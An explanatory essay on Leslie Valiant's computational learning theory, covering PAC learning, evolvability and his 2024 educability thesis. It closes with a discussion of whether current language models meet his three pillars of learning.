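# Leslie Valiant on educability and the risks of AI

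## From a theory of learning to ecorithms, 1984 to 2013

Leslie Valiant is a computer scientist at Harvard University and the founder of computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can learn from examples in a feasible amount of time. He published the theory's central definition in 1984 and later extended it to evolution and parts of human thought. Building on this mathematics, he argued in 2024 that civilization exists because of human "educability", a capacity to learn from experience, to learn from what others teach and to combine the two. He considers "intelligence" the wrong word for this capacity because nobody can define the term. He also draws on the early mathematics to argue that fears of AI systems taking control of human affairs are misplaced, since what machines do is a process that science can understand.

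Valiant was born in Budapest and grew up in England. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, took a doctorate at Warwick and became known for his work in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem inherently needs. His best-known early result concerns the permanent, a function of a square table of numbers with the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. The determinant is easy to compute, but Valiant showed that computing the permanent is as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. He also conjectured that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. This conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, remained unproved from the late 1970s until November 23, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I’ve been drinking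 wine in my kitchen*. Valiant won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for 2010.

### Why learning, and why not just statistics

Valiant told the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2024 podcast interview that complexity theory, his own field, was "no good" if it could not help with the basic problems of the mind. So he turned to AI and asked which of the topics on its conference programmes (planning, search, reasoning, learning) was fundamental. He settled on learning almost at once, partly because it is so reliable. Children everywhere learn thousands of words, he said in Quanta Magazine's *Searching for the Algorithms Underlying Life*, and a phenomenon that reproducible ought to have a quantitative explanation.

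Valiant next asked why the existing statistical theory of inference had not explained cognition. He read John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap on probability and found that neither gave a way to tell when a learner has enough data or computing time to do what it does. E. M. Gold and Vladimir Vapnik had worked on parts of the problem, Gold with a model of learning based on computability and Vapnik with a statistical one. According to Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, Valiant's new contribution in 1984 was to insist that data and computation both matter and that one can measure both.

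Theorists were not expecting this. In the *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Leslie Gabriel Valiant* (2017), Valiant described the work's reception to his collaborator Michael Kearns. At the conference where Valiant presented it, a sympathetic colleague came and stood next to him to show support, and asked, "Are you serious?"

### PAC learning

An animal might have to learn which plants are safe to eat. Each plant has n yes/no features, such as whether it is red or spiny. Some true rule f separates the edible plants from the rest. The animal knows only that f belongs to some class C of possible rules. Plants turn up at random with fixed frequencies, given by a distribution D that the animal does not know either. It sees m correctly labeled plants and chooses a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree about the next plant from D.

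An algorithm PAC-learns the class C if, for every rule f in C, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule h whose error is at most ε. It must also run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. (A running time of n² is polynomial, but 2ⁿ, which doubles with each added feature, is not.) "Approximately correct" refers to ε, which allows some error because very rare plants may never turn up in the sample. "Probably" refers to δ, which allows some chance of failure because any sample may be unrepresentative.

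This form became standard. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, used a slightly different one, in which the learner is given only positive examples, may query an "oracle", and may err in only one direction.

How many examples are enough? Suppose the learner works with a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is true, and always outputs a rule that fits every example it has seen. Call a rule bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules. The chance that at least one of them survives cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so it is at most |H| · e^(−εm). Require that to be no more than δ, take logarithms, and the result is

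m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Suppose there are 20 features and the candidate rules are conjunctions, such as "red and smooth and not bitter". A conjunction can require a feature, forbid it or leave it out, so there are 3²⁰ rules, or about 3.5 billion, and ln|H| is about 21.97. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(1/δ) is about 4.61. The sum, 26.58, divided by 0.05 gives 532 examples. After seeing 532 plants, out of about a million possible combinations of features, the learner can be 99% confident of a rule that is wrong about at most one new plant in twenty. Raising the confidence to 99.99% increases the number of examples only to 624, but cutting the error to 1% instead increases it to 2,658.

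The learner still has to find a rule that fits, and it cannot try all 3.5 billion. Valiant's paper contains a quick method. The learner starts with a rule that both requires and forbids every feature, 40 conditions in all. For each edible plant it sees, it removes every condition the plant violates; a red plant eliminates "not red". Edible plants satisfy every condition of the true rule, so the learner never removes any of those. The final rule may reject some edible plants, but it never accepts a poisonous one. The procedure takes about 21,000 simple checks.

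Conjunctions are an easy case. The bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, so even enormous classes need few examples. Servedio points out that a polynomial number of examples suffices for the class of all rules that a circuit of polynomial size can compute, which includes nearly anything one would want to learn. But finding a rule that fits the examples is not always feasible, and small changes in the task can decide whether it is. If the true rule is that at least one of three conjunctions holds, and the learner must answer in that same form, then (under a standard assumption) no polynomial-time algorithm will work, because it could also solve the hard problem of colouring a graph with three colours. If the learner can instead answer with a long list of short either/or clauses, the problem becomes easy. Statistics was not enough because the difficulty of learning can change even when the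 data stay the same.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound on error is an average, so a learner with a 5% error rate may still be wrong every time about one kind of plant. Valiant told Carroll that the guarantee is very weak for any single case, and he concluded that people should be careful with AI in safety-critical work.

The guarantee also lapses when the distribution changes. An animal that learned what to eat in the savannah has no such guarantee in a rain forest. This matters for Valiant's claim that computer science has more or less solved the problem of induction, David Hume's question of what entitles anyone to expect the future to resemble the past. PAC learning does give one precise sense in which generalizing from examples is justified, but it assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, which is the assumption Hume questioned. Valiant qualifies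 his claim, saying the problem is solved in the domain where the definition applies.

Most theorists believe that no feasible learner can acquire certain rules. Valiant connected this idea with cryptography in 1984. A good cipher is easy to compute for anyone who holds the key, but an eavesdropper who sees many messages along with their encrypted versions must not be able to work out how to read the next one. In other words, the cipher must not be learnable. Kearns and Valiant later sharpened the argument with public-key systems, in which anybody can encrypt but only the key's owner can decrypt. An eavesdropper can produce as many labelled examples of decryption as she likes by encrypting her own messages. If she could generalize from them in polynomial time, the system would not be secure.

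These results all rest on unproved assumptions, and some assumptions of that kind were refuted or weakened in 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how slow any algorithm for a standard logic problem must be. At least one hardness result in Servedio's survey loses its premise. On December 5 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards. So the list of rules that are infeasible to learn may need revision. The general claim is less vulnerable, because it needs only some secure cipher to exist, and the October algorithm, though faster than anyone expected, is still far from polynomial. If P equaled NP, every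 reasonable class would be learnable, but that question is still open, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

Neural networks, however, routinely learn rules from classes that are intractable according to the theory. Kearns raised this objection with Valiant in 2017, and Valiant replied that the PAC model defines what a learner should achieve but leaves open how. He said people use heuristics on hard problems all the time without knowing why they work. That is a fair defence, because the hardness theorems concern the worst rule in a class, and the rules found in nature may be much easier to learn. But it is also a concession that the theory defines success for a modern AI system without explaining why the system succeeds.

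### Ecorithms

In 2013 Valiant published a book for general readers, *Probably Approximately Correct*, which extends the idea beyond computers. It introduces the term "ecorithm" for an algorithm that learns from an environment that it does not control and that nobody has modelled in advance. An ecorithm is judged by how well it does in that environment, whereas a procedure for long division is right or wrong on its own terms. In Valiant's usage, a toddler with a ball, a network that sorts photographs of cats, and a species under natural selection all run ecorithms. A solar system does not, because he requires some minimum of computation and learning that makes the system more effective.

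Valiant argues that a single theory should cover both learning and evolution, because an individual acquires everything it knows through one or the other. He told Quanta Magazine in 2016 that the hardest knowledge for machines is what humans got from evolution or from crawling around as infants. For example, everyone knows what happens if you squeeze a paper cup full of hot coffee, but hardly anyone has written it down. He expected the algorithms behind learning and evolution to turn out to be tangible and understandable, which was also why he was calm about superintelligence in the same interview.

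The book also divides knowledge into "theoryful" and "theoryless". Physics is theoryful because people derive predictions from a theory they believe. Most everyday competence is theoryless. A fluent speaker may be unable to state the rules but reliably produces good sentences, because the skill comes from many examples. PAC learning explains why theoryless knowledge can be dependable, but such knowledge also has every limit of the PAC guarantee. Someone who had learned from 532 savannah plants could not count on eating safely in the rain forest, whereas someone with a correct theory of plant toxins could.

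### Evolution as a weak learner

The idea that evolution resembles learning is old, and Valiant's contribution was to ask how strong a learner evolution is. *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) treats a genome as encoding a rule r for responding to conditions x, such as when to produce a certain protein. Each condition has a best response f(x), and both r(x) and f(x) are either +1 or −1. The fitness of r is the sum of f(x)r(x)D(x) over all conditions, where D(x) is the probability of condition x. It is 1 if r always responds correctly and 0 if r does no better than a coin toss. Each generation tries a limited number of mutations, and survival depends only on this total. A PAC learner has more information because it can examine individual examples to find out what went wrong.

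For some rules the score is enough. Suppose the ideal response is "act when features 1 and 4 are both present", all combinations of features are equally likely, and the organism starts with "act when feature 2 is present", which has a fitness of 0. A mutation that swaps feature 2 for feature 1 raises the fitness to 0.5, and another that adds feature 4 raises it to 1. With n features there are only about n² such mutations to try at each stage, few enough for a real population. Valiant proved that rules of this kind, conjunctions that forbid no feature, can always evolve this way when all combinations are equally likely.

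Parity rules cannot evolve in this model. A parity rule says "act when an odd number of the features in some set are present". If the organism has the wrong set, even by a single feature, it responds correctly exactly half the time and scores 0. All wrong sets score the same, so selection cannot favor those closer to the right one. An ordinary PAC learner can easily learn parity by treating each example as an equation and solving the system with school algebra. Evolution in this model is therefore strictly weaker than learning.

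The proof uses statistical-query learning, a model that Kearns had devised for other reasons, in which the learner never sees individual examples and can ask only for statistics about them. Valiant showed that whatever can evolve can also be learned in that way. Vitaly Feldman then showed that evolvability is equivalent to statistical-query learning in which the learner can ask only how well a guess correlates with the target. That equivalence lets theorists translate learning algorithms into evolutionary ones. It also led to a proof, in Feldman's *Distribution Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), that even conjunctions cannot evolve under every distribution in Valiant's original model. Broader classes can evolve this way if the measure of fitness takes account of how wrong a response is.

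The theory does not go far toward explaining the speed of actual evolution. Blind search would take exponential time, and the theory shows that selection can do far better for certain simple rules under certain conditions. Valiant suggests that complex organs evolved through a long series of stages, each with a target that earlier stages and the environment happened to put within reach. This sketch is plausible, but nobody has identified the algorithm that biology runs. He told Kearns that evolution looks like an "almost implausibly weak" form of learning, and that biologists have no good computer simulation of it producing complex mechanisms, which one would expect them to have if they fully understood the process. He does not doubt that evolution happened, and he grants that the lack of simulations is not a conclusive argument, since the conditions of early life are unknown.

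### A hostile review

The blogger Peter McCluskey questioned the book's usefulness in a 2016 Bayesian Investor review, also titled *Probably Approximately Correct*. He wrote that Valiant gives learnability a rigorous meaning and added, "I suppose that's important for something, but I can't recall what." He thought Eric Baum's *What Is Thought?* explained evolution as learning much better, and he found much in the last chapters half-right at best. His only detailed objection was to Valiant's advice that AI researchers order their teaching materials from simple to complex, as schools do. McCluskey replied that children develop a good part of their intelligence before school, with little guidance about the order of topics, and that progress in AI seemed to be coming from unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled data.

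The remark about learnability is funny, but the definition can be used to calculate how many examples a learner needs, and it explains why a learner cannot learn some rules however many examples it sees. Baum may well explain the ideas better, but McCluskey's review does not discuss the result about which rules selection can and cannot reach, which is what Valiant added to the old analogy.

Valiant and McCluskey are each partly right about teaching order. Valiant's argument, which dates from 1984, is that if a learner can acquire only fairly simple concepts in one step, a teacher has to break a complicated concept into parts and present them in sequence. This is consistent with toddlers picking up words unaided, since Valiant counts words as easy, and with the fact that hardly any child works out the laws of planetary motion by looking at the sky. For machines, though, McCluskey was right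 about the trend. The language models that came after his review got most of their ability from predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, with little of the careful lesson planning Valiant had in mind. Valiant can still describe this as learning from labelled examples, with the next word as the label, and he told Carroll that the expensive training of such models is exactly what his theory was about.

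## The educability thesis of 2024

In *The Importance of Being Educable* (2024), Valiant asks which single capability allowed humans, and no other species, to build a civilization. He thinks that because humans evolved quickly, the decisive change may have been small, perhaps a combination of a few older abilities. His answer, educability, is such a combination. He gave a compact version that December in the paper *The Parameters of Educability* (Valiant, 2024) and has explained the idea in several interviews. The account below follows the paper and the interviews rather than the book.

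### Why not intelligence?

Valiant rejects "intelligence", the answer most people would give to his question, because nobody can state what behavior to look for in an intelligent person. He told Guy Kawasaki, in the podcast interview *Leslie Valiant*, that the A in SAT, the American college admissions test, first stood for "aptitude", then for "assessment", and now officially stands for nothing. His book cites an American Psychological Association report that 24 experts asked to define intelligence gave somewhat different definitions. In the Harvard Gazette's *When we say ‘smart,’ what do we mean?* he said that the term had reached its "expiration date" for both humans and machines. He also thinks AI advanced because researchers worked on learning from examples, which had a definition they could use to compare algorithms, while "intelligence" gave them no clear goal.

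Psychologists reply that intelligence can be measured as a common factor, g, which predicts a good deal. Charles Spearman proposed g in 1904 to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Modern tests estimate it from scores on many different tasks. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of about 0.8 between g at age 11 and examination results at 16. Valiant knows about such correlations and is unimpressed. He told Kawasaki that a food label promises more than a correlation between eating the product and being less hungry.

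The joke is good, but it doesn't prove as much as he needs it to, because thermometers were useful long before anyone could say what temperature was. Still, g lacks a specification, an account of what someone with a lot of it can do and how. An engineer needs that to build a machine, but a school may not need it to tell which pupils will struggle.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter did offer a specification in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define an agent's intelligence as its average success over every environment that a computer could simulate, with simple environments counting for more:

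intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.

So intelligence has at least one behavioral definition, and in the paper Valiant makes the more careful claim that none has won wide acceptance. Legg and Hutter's definition would not satisfy him anyway. He wants a mathematical statement of what a capability achieves and to know that a computer can achieve it in polynomial time. Their definition meets only the first requirement, because no program can calculate K for every environment. The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, however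 unintelligent, some choice of language gives it nearly the top score.

### Three pillars

Valiant builds educability from three existing mathematical models. Pillar A, learning from experience, is PAC learning, the theory under which a forager could learn from 532 plants which ones are safe to eat.

Pillar B is learning by instruction, and its model is universal computation. In 1936 Alan Turing described a single machine that can imitate any other machine, given a description of that machine and its input. A cook who hears a recipe once and then follows it does something similar. Pillar B is appealing because it takes little effort. The forager needed hundreds of labeled plants to learn a rule that a companion could have passed on in a sentence. Valiant's favorite example is a lecture course on quantum mechanics, after which students can use the results of experiments they never performed.

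Pillar C, chaining and applying knowledge from both sources, uses Robust Logic, a system Valiant published in 2000 for reasoning with rules that are only mostly accurate. The reasoning takes place in what he calls the Mind's Eye, a counterpart of human working memory. It holds a "scene" made of a few tokens, each standing for an object, with their properties and relations. For example, one token might have the property "tusk" and a second the property "grey", with the relation "part of" linking the first to the second. Applying the rule "anything that has a tusk as a part is an elephant" adds the label "elephant" to the second token, and another rule can then use that label. A person planning an evening reasons the same way, by imagining a situation, predicting what follows from an action, and continuing from there.

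An educable system also needs symbolic names, so that a teacher can attach an arbitrary new word to a concept the learner does not yet have. The learner can then collect examples under that word, memorize a rule that mentions it, or both. This lets the learner combine knowledge from pillar A with knowledge from pillar B.

Valiant proposes that the three pillars together persuasively describe a uniquely human capability, and that no two of them would do so. He compares them to Newton's laws of motion, which together describe a far richer system than any one of them does alone.

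In *What Does It Really Mean to Learn?* (The New Yorker, August 2024), Joshua Rothman was interested in how knowledge can become useful long after someone acquires it. He imagines a doctor seeing a patient with a pain in the side. The doctor rules out appendicitis, notices a cycling logo on the patient's water bottle, remembers an article about dangerous bike lanes, and concludes that the patient bruised a rib in a fall. The example is an appealing illustration of pillar C, but Rothman had to invent it because Valiant does not go into such detail, and a doctor who was merely clever might also have asked about the bicycle.

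### Chaining rules that are sometimes wrong

Cheng (2018), in *AI Reasoning Systems*, summarizes Valiant's reasons for chaining rules instead of learning each conclusion directly. One is that many situations are too rare to supply enough examples. But learned rules are only mostly true, so it is not obvious that a conclusion drawn from several of them is reliable. In classical logic, by contrast, true premises guarantee a true conclusion.

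Suppose a cook has learned that a pan on a lit stove is hot, and that a hot pan has a hot handle. The first rule is wrong in at most 2% of kitchen scenes and the second in at most 3%. Together they imply that a pan on a lit stove has a hot handle. In 1,000 typical scenes, the first rule fails in at most 20 and the second in at most 30, so at most 50 scenes break either rule. In the other scenes, at least 950 of them, both rules hold and so does the conclusion, which is therefore wrong in at most 5% of scenes.

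The argument does not require the two kinds of error to be independent. If they were, at least one rule would fail in 4.94% of scenes, and if they overlapped as much as possible, 3%. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, credits Valiant with showing that conclusions reached by chaining learned rules stay reliable in this sense. Juba adds that the same holds for any valid deduction from any number of premises, with the conclusion's error rate at most the sum of the premises' error rates. He also proves that no smaller bound can be guaranteed without knowing more about the distribution.

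The argument does require both error rates to refer to the same distribution of scenes. The 3% does not apply to a cook who learned on metal handles and now faces wooden ones. This requirement is a difficulty for educability, because Valiant presents pillar C as a way of combining knowledge acquired at widely different times. He raised the problem himself with Carroll, asking why joining two pieces of knowledge from different contexts should not produce nonsense. Robust Logic answers that question for a shared distribution. It does not cover joining a rule from childhood to one from last week's lecture, unless both happen to be accurate in the situation at hand. The student may also have no error rate for a taught rule, having sampled no examples.

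Like any PAC bound, the 5% is also an average over all scenes. If one scene in ten has a pan on a lit stove, the conclusion could be wrong in half of those scenes.

A rule may also apply many times within one scene. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with the rule that all squirrels are grey: one brown squirrel makes the rule false for the whole scene, however many are grey. In Cheng's account of Robust Logic, the total error can therefore grow with the number of rules multiplied by the number of ways of fitting objects into them. With ten rules about pairs of objects and seven objects in view, that is 10 × 7², or 490 applications. To keep the total error below 5%, the learner must get each rule's error down to about 0.01%. With 70 objects, the requirement is a hundred times stricter. On this arithmetic, a small working memory helps to keep reasoning reliable,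 even though it looks like a defect.

Loizos Michael and Valiant tried chaining on real text. According to Cheng, they turned about half a million sentences of news into scenes and had a program learn rules for predicting words. The program then added the conclusions of some rules to the scenes and learned again from the enriched versions. When the scenes recorded only which verbs connected which words, this raised average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.5%. When they also recorded which words stood near each other, accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 80.2%. The experiment showed that chaining learned rules is feasible on a fair scale. Cheng also points out that Robust Logic needs somebody to supply the form of the rules in advance, which may be the hardest part to learn.

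### Five parameters and no single score

Two computers can both be universal in Turing's sense and still differ in memory and speed. Valiant argues that educable systems differ in many more ways, and he discusses five of these "parameters" at length.

Belief Choice is a learner's policy for deciding which outside information to accept, based on its source or its fit with what the learner already believes. Young children already have such policies. When two adults give different names for an unfamiliar object, children up to age three side with the adult they know better, even if that adult has named things wrongly before. By five, they prefer a near-stranger with a better record. Belief Verification means checking the content of a belief against the world. The learner can compare it with remembered cases, chain it with other beliefs to look for a contradiction, or run an experiment.

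Teaching to Reason concerns methods of argument. Valiant does not think there is one correct way to reason. Chaining is a general mechanism, and arithmetic, probability and arguments from cause and effect are different sets of rules that run on it. Some are inborn, but people discovered others and taught them to everybody else. On his reading, a few scientists in the Age of Reason adopted particular methods of argument that worked well in physics, but humanity's general powers of thought did not improve.

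The management rules for the Mind's Eye determine which tokens to drop when a new scene begins, since there is room for only a few. New Concept Formation covers ways of inventing concepts without a teacher, such as joining two existing ones. A learner with 10,000 concepts has about 50 million pairs to choose from. It might keep the surprising pairs, the unusually common ones, or every pair that has turned up at least three times. The last option gives it more concepts to think with but takes more computation.

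Valiant concludes from this that no single score can rank minds, mainly because the best Belief Choice policy depends on where one lives. For example, two learners each hear 100 claims, 40 from family and 60 from strangers, and the family's claims are all true. One learner believes everybody and the other believes only family. Each gains a point for every true belief and loses a point for every false one. If all the strangers' claims are also true, the trusting learner scores 100 and the other scores 40. If 50 of the strangers' claims are false, the trusting learner has 50 true beliefs and 50 false ones and scores zero, while the other still scores 40.

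Valiant is right that neither of these two learners ranks above the other in every environment, but a single score can still be useful. Once someone fixes the mix of environments, an average will rank the learners. Here the trusting one scores higher whenever honest environments make up more than 40% of the mix. Legg and Hutter's formula is an average of this kind. Valiant's best reply is that there is no natural choice of mix, so the score partly reflects the judgment of whoever chose it. His argument is even weaker against g, because whether people who do well at one task also tend to do well at others is an empirical question that counting parameters cannot settle.

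### Beliefs without a check

Valiant told Carroll that working on the model had made him appreciate a human weakness. Educability is a powerful way to take in beliefs, but its definition doesn't include any ability to check whether they are true. People follow a fictional film as easily as a factual one, and they can absorb a political theory in an afternoon without knowing whether it is good for them.

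Belief Verification is a parameter, and pillar C can already expose a contradiction between a new belief and an old one, but the learner usually lacks the evidence to check a new belief. A physics student cannot repeat all the experiments behind a lecture course, and somebody who hears of an event on the other side of the world cannot go and look. For claims about distant centuries, some of the evidence can never be obtained. In *Why Education Should Be Humanity’s Central Focus*, Valiant adds an evolutionary explanation. When our ancestors learned to find food and shelter, they were not being deceived about what food and shelter were, so trust served them well.

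The anthropologist Joseph Henrich goes further, treating trust as part of what makes culture work. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon spend several days preparing bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Many of the steps look pointless because boiling alone removes the bitter taste, but a cook who skipped them would be slowly poisoned and notice nothing wrong for years. A learner who insisted on checking each step would do worse than a credulous one. If Henrich is right, a species with a much stricter Belief Choice policy might never have accumulated enough knowledge for a civilization, and some of the weakness Valiant found is necessary for the ability.

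Walter Cummins, in a review also titled *The Importance of Being Educable*, thinks the problem splits the book into two conflicting parts. To him, the three pillars seem to describe practical problem-solving, the kind that produces vaccines and rockets. He asks what pillar C would be for a student who has completed pillar B by reading Plato's *Republic* under a good teacher, and whether it would mean founding an ideal state. When Valiant turns to belief systems in the last chapters and notes how well educated Germany was before the Second World War, Cummins sees a reversal of everything that came before.

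Cummins is a little unfair about Plato, because a reader who applies an argument from the *Republic* to next month's election is chaining in Valiant's sense. The real difference from rocketry is that a bad political theory may flourish for decades instead of failing as a bad rocket does. Valiant's definition counts both as successful education because it concerns how a learner acquires and applies beliefs, whatever those beliefs are. It is therefore a plausible account of how civilizations arise, but it gives no reason to expect them to improve.

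### Is educability unique to humans?

None of the three pillars is unique to humans. Learning from experience is ancient, and Valiant told the Harvard Gazette that even the simplest animals can chain together what they have learned. Instruction is the most distinctively human pillar, but apes can copy a complicated demonstration, and a honeybee can dance to show its nestmates the direction and distance of food they have never visited. Valiant's book describes chimpanzees who escaped from a zoo enclosure by a fallen tree after one worked out how and the rest copied it. He told Kawasaki that this makes them look "pretty smart" but not educable, because human instruction is much more general.

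The claim of uniqueness therefore rests on the combination of all three pillars, and an animal with only one or two does not refute it. This protects the claim from most counterexamples, perhaps too well, because without a test of educability nobody can say how much of all three an animal would need to refute it.

Researchers on cumulative culture, the process by which each generation improves on what it inherited, have tested much the same question. In a 2012 experiment, Lewis Dean, Kevin Laland and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and small children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage, and no capuchin did. Children in most groups reached it in far less time, and those who did best had received more instruction from the other children, copied more and been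 given more of the others' rewards. This supports Valiant on the importance of pillar B. It also points to a gap in his model, which describes what a learner can absorb but not why anybody would bother to teach. Laland makes teaching central to his own account in *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* (2017).

The thesis also has difficulty explaining when civilization began. Valiant guesses that educability is at least 300,000 years old and may have begun in a species before ours. He reasons that no known mutation has swept through the whole human population in the last few tens of thousands of years, so biology cannot explain the sudden arrival of farming, and knowledge first had to accumulate at a growing rate. But if people were educable for nearly 300,000 years before anyone planted a field, educability was at most a necessary condition, and something else determined when civilization began.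 Henrich suggests it was the number of people who could learn from one another. He has argued that Tasmanians lost some of their technology after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because too few skilled people remained for others to copy, although archaeologists dispute this.

Cecilia Heyes disagrees with Valiant about the origin of the capability itself. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) she argues that humans inherit imitation and the understanding of other minds largely through culture rather than genes, as they do reading. Valiant already says this about methods of reasoning. If Heyes is right about the rest, people teach each other part of pillar B, and searching for a mutation behind that part would be misguided. Valiant describes what one learner does more exactly than any of these three authors, but he offers much less evidence about actual learners.

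Valiant acknowledges the lack of evidence. When Kawasaki asked how educability varies with age, sex or culture, he said that there had been no studies and that somebody would first have to develop a test. He proposes a test that would last an hour or a semester and score only what people learn during it. The material would have to be artificial or obscure so that earlier knowledge gave no advantage. Psychologists have used similar methods. In "dynamic assessment", an examiner tests a child, teaches the child something and tests again. In one part of the Modern Language Aptitude Test of 1959, people learn the number words of an invented language and are then tested on them.

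A test of this kind is hard to reconcile with the paper on parameters. Valiant told Carroll that if the concept means anything, it should be possible to measure how much of it a person has. But how much someone learns in an hour depends on which sources they trust, how they manage working memory and which methods of reasoning they already know, and these are supposed to make a single scale impossible. The scores might also correlate closely with g, which would not be surprising given how well g predicts five years of schooling. In that case Valiant would have supplied a clearer account of something psychologists already measure, rather than a replacement for it.

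## Are today's AI systems educable?

In 2024 Valiant did not consider AI systems educable. He told Kawasaki that ChatGPT meets one of the three requirements, learning from examples, and he reached the same conclusion about current AI systems in general in a paper that December. He told Carroll that companies train language models to predict the next piece of text, and that when people see any other ability in them, such as reasoning, that is their own intuition. He said a model might "by luck" be doing something more, but he thought it probably wasn't.

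Valiant added in the December paper that these systems are generally not "standalone", because a language model's developers choose its training examples, whereas a person has to decide which outside information to act on. He expected progress to come from systems with many learned "boxes", perhaps trained on different data to recognize different concepts, and a way to chain their conclusions. He thought such reasoning would probably be achieved first in limited subjects, because reasoning about everything a language model can discuss would take too much computation.

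### Valiant's position in 2026

Valiant has since changed his mind about part of this. In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (Valiant, May 12, 2026), he observes that most language models can now determine whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, although nobody trained them on whether Greek philosophers owned such appliances. He presumes that they do this as people do, by chaining rules they learned separately. He also counts "chain-of-thought", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, as a form of chaining.

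Valiant's complaint is now about reliability. Learning theory explains why language models write fluent prose, but he sees no comparable reason to trust its content. Robust Logic guarantees a minimum accuracy for conclusions reached by chaining learned rules together, but he knows of no such guarantee for reasoning chained together in ordinary text.

Valiant no longer thinks that learning rules about relationships takes a prohibitive amount of computation, and he proposes recoding the text before the model sees it. Suppose a story says that Bob insulted Joe and that Sue likes Joe, and the rule to learn is that people take revenge on those who insult their friends. A program would tag Bob as an insulter, Joe as both insulted and liked, and Sue as someone who likes another person. The rule then becomes a check for four tags in the right places, and rules of that form are among those Valiant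 proved learnable in 1984. He hopes the recoding will need at most about ten tokens for each original one, so a text of 1,000 tokens would grow to 10,000. His original encoding could need a million yes/no entries for "likes" alone.

The tags lose some information. If Joan likes Bill in the same story, the tags no longer show who likes whom, and the learner might predict that Joan will take revenge on Bob. Valiant's proof covers only scenes in which no relation occurs twice, and most novels would not meet that condition. He believes a trained network can get around this limit, but he presents the method as a proposal that still needs experiments.

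Valiant seems to overstate one criticism of current systems when he writes that a model loses whatever it has worked out about relations each time it produces another token. A transformer, the standard design, can keep its internal representations of earlier tokens and use them for every later one. It cannot, however, feed a result from its last layers back into its first ones without writing it out as tokens.

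### Teaching a model through its prompt

Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that a language model can pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. The prompt may contain a few worked examples or just an instruction. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, someone can paste in a company's expense rules and ask whether a taxi to the airport qualifies, and the model will apply the rules although they were not in its training data.

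A model that keeps nothing from a prompt after the session can still meet Valiant's definition of pillar B. He models instruction on Turing's universal machine, which does not change when it receives a new program. The program is stored on the machine's tape, and the machine reads it as it runs. A prompt plays the same role for a model, and Turing's machine would likewise lose its program if the tape were wiped.

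This limitation matters more for pillar C, which is supposed to combine things learned at widely different times. Developers partly solve it by having a system save notes to a file and read them in later sessions.

Training a fact into a model's weights is harder. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B" and found that the models could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. When the statement was in the prompt, models could reverse it easily. These models are three years old, but the contrast is relevant to Valiant's requirement, repeated in 2026, that a learner should understand an instruction after being told once, without needing thousands of similar ones.

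It can also be unclear whether a model is learning from the instructions or the examples in its prompt. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, gave models a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. When translating into Kalamang, the best model scored 45.8 out of 100 for similarity to a reference translation, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 57.0.

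In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of the book separately. They found that nearly all the benefit came from its translated sample sentences and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. So although the task looks like a pure case of pillar B, the models were mostly doing pillar A inside the prompt. Current models are much stronger and may make better use of the explanations. The expense rules are a clearer case of instruction, since that prompt need not contain any examples.

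Valiant's remark about standalone systems is also partly out of date. Developers still choose most of what a model trains on, but an agent, a model that acts through tools over many steps, may search the web and read pages that nobody selected for it. It therefore needs a Belief Choice policy. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described one in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They trained a model to rank instructions by source, putting the developer's above the user's and both above any it finds in a web page.

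### Reasoning in steps

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more computation and keep partial results, so the growing text serves as a sort of Mind's Eye. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to get models to reason step by step, as the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield describes in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 637*. Models also often solve problems by writing code. An agent can run that code, read any error message and try again.

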